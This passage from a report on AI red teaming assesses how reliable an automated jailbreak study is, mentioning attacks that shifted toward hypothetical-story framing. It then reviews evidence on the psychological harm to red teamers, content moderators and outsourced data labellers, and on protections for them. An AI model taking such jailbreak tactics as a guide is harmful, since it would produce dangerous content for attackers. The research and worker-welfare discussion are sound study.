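Secrecy makes Tava's study harder to verify. Tava used public benchmarks and open-weight models and published the training settings, so another team could repeat the experiment. But the attacker's wording was partly random, so a rerun would produce different attacks. Outsiders can't check the original ones, which matters because software made all the judgements. A classifier decided which of the 110,592 training attacks had succeeded, another program sorted the successes by type of tactic, and nobody audited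 the labels by hand. If the classifier tended to mistake harmless fiction for a real answer, part of the reported shift towards hypothetical stories could be an error, and readers couldn't tell.

A confidential review would reduce this problem without publishing the attacks. Tava could let two outside researchers label a random sample of 300 successful attacks and the answers to them, so that readers would know how far to trust the results. If the researchers found 30 wrong verdicts, the error rate would be about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%.

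Tava also left the chemical and biological category out of a test set drawn from HarmBench, which reduced the set from 200 requests to 172. Tava never scored that set, so the omission did not affect the published results. If somebody scores it later, the result won't be comparable with success rates on all 200 requests, and it won't cover the subject where failures could be most serious. The exclusion was also only a partial precaution, because Tava kept all the AdvBench requests, including those for bomb-making instructions, and divided them between training and testing.

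### Distress among testers

Few studies have directly examined how red teaming affects the people who do it, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out. The best before-and-after evidence comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are stereotyped as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

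Participants' distress and negative emotions each rose by an average of about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of reactions such as a pounding heart or a feeling that the future would go badly. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and participants described a sense of purpose in protecting others like themselves.

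The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress could have come from being reminded of discrimination rather than from red teaming. It also measured only the immediate effect, and only on people who were testing for prejudice against themselves. A tester with no personal connection to the subject might react less strongly.

Professional red teamers have described longer-lasting problems. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, and interviews with 22. Some reported intrusive thoughts, constant alertness and moral injury, which is distress from acting against one's own moral code. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then used that language in the work. Testers who were good at drawing out harmful answers could feel worse about themselves for it.

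However, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, and typical sleep quality was between fair and good. Only nine respondents did red teaming, and recruitment through companies and personal referrals may have missed people who had left because of distress. The survey therefore can't show how common these problems are among red teamers.

Unlike moderators, red teamers help to create the material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this may cause harm even though no real person is on the other side of the conversation. They cite an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character and showed physical signs of stress despite knowing that it was not real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when the character communicated only by text. However, Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had only short conversations,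 generally felt positive about the work.

### Evidence from content moderators

More data exist on content moderators, who decide whether online posts break a platform's rules. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and 28.8% had low wellbeing. In an earlier online survey of moderators, 34.6% reported moderate to severe distress. Distressed people may be more likely to answer an open survey, so the lower figure, based on an 80% response rate, is probably less biased, at least for that company.

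In a survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as the least exposed group. Rotating staff so that nobody sees such content daily might therefore help, but the survey isn't proof of this, because distressed moderators may also remember more of the content as distressing.

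Automation reduces this exposure but does not end it, because somebody still has to check a sample of the output. Feffer and colleagues ran simulations in which models wrote all the attacks, but they had to read stories about murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

### Pay and outsourcing

AI companies often outsource data labelling, sometimes including the labelling of harmful material. Tabletowo's *Za grosze godzinami oglądają porno i tortury. Tak się robi AI* recounts a 2023 Time magazine investigation into Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya earned at most $2 an hour labelling abusive text for OpenAI. Workers said they had to read and classify 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at about half that.

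The workers said that each passage took two to four minutes and earned them at most 7 to 12 cents. Anthropic's crowdworkers in the United States could earn at least $15 an hour in 2022 for attacking a chatbot. Living costs differ between Kenya and the United States, but the material also differed, and in Kenya it included descriptions of torture and sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had not known about the working conditions and that the contractor was responsible for them.

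Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan labeller who started in 2017, describes similar pay, $1.33 to $2 an hour, in Digitalic's *Il lavoro sporco dietro l'AI*. She says she labelled violent and pornographic material without warning or psychological support. She now leads the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions. According to Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026), Kenyan workers who do AI training and moderation are still underpaid. The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former moderators are seeking to hold Meta and Sama accountable over pay and psychological harm.

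Most of these accounts concern labelling and moderation, not red teaming, but they are relevant because red-teaming data also need judgements, and developers can buy those judgements from the same kinds of firms. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. In April 2026 Sama made more than 1,000 workers redundant after Meta ended a contract. Any counselling tied to such a job may end with it, although symptoms can continue. If the online shop hires Swahili-speaking reviewers through an outsourcing firm, the contract should specify their pay and their access to support after the work ends.

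### Protections and how well they work

The simplest protection is to tell workers, before they accept a task, what they will see. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers and found no shared standard for warnings. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers and data quality. They may be right, since a warning about self-harm could put off people with experience of it, whose judgements would be especially useful. But without a warning, they would discover the subject only after starting. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), based on design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives, found that the groups disagreed about how to communicate risks.

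Kim and colleagues took more precautions. They excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, let participants stop at any time with full pay, watched them for distress, and offered a guided breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. No participant reported lasting distress. Participants filled in the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise and debriefing, so the study doesn't show whether either helped.

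Such care takes time. Each session lasted 120 to 150 minutes, including a research interview and at most 45 minutes of attacks. Participants received $38 each, or $760 in total, about $15 for each of their 52 successful attacks. That excludes the cost of the researchers trained in counselling who monitored the sessions.

Software can blur images or show them in black and white, which some studies found reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. These tools do little for people who read or write text. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that using a prepared list of prompts helped because someone else had thought of them. But a tester who only sends prepared prompts adds no new attacks, so this protection works better for repeating old tests than for collecting data.

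Evidence on counselling and training is mixed. All the workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but their general distress and wellbeing were not significantly better. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, so employers may need to convince staff that managers won't hear what they tell a counsellor.

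In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025), Savio, Balammal and colleagues followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme run by their employer, the outsourcing company TaskUs. Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly, and burnout rose only slightly. However, the researchers work for TaskUs, and the study had no control group. Only 131 moderators had results at the last stage, and some of the others may have quit because the work was harming them. The moderators had also been in the job for an average of two months before the first measurement, so some harm could already have occurred.

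Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators support to create a control group. Researchers could instead give everyone basic support and assign an additional measure at random, or compare two programmes. *Secondary distress in violence researchers* describes a randomised trial of group debriefings for people who study violence, with distress measured before and after. A similar trial with red teamers could follow those who leave as well as those who stay, and continue for several months after testing ends.
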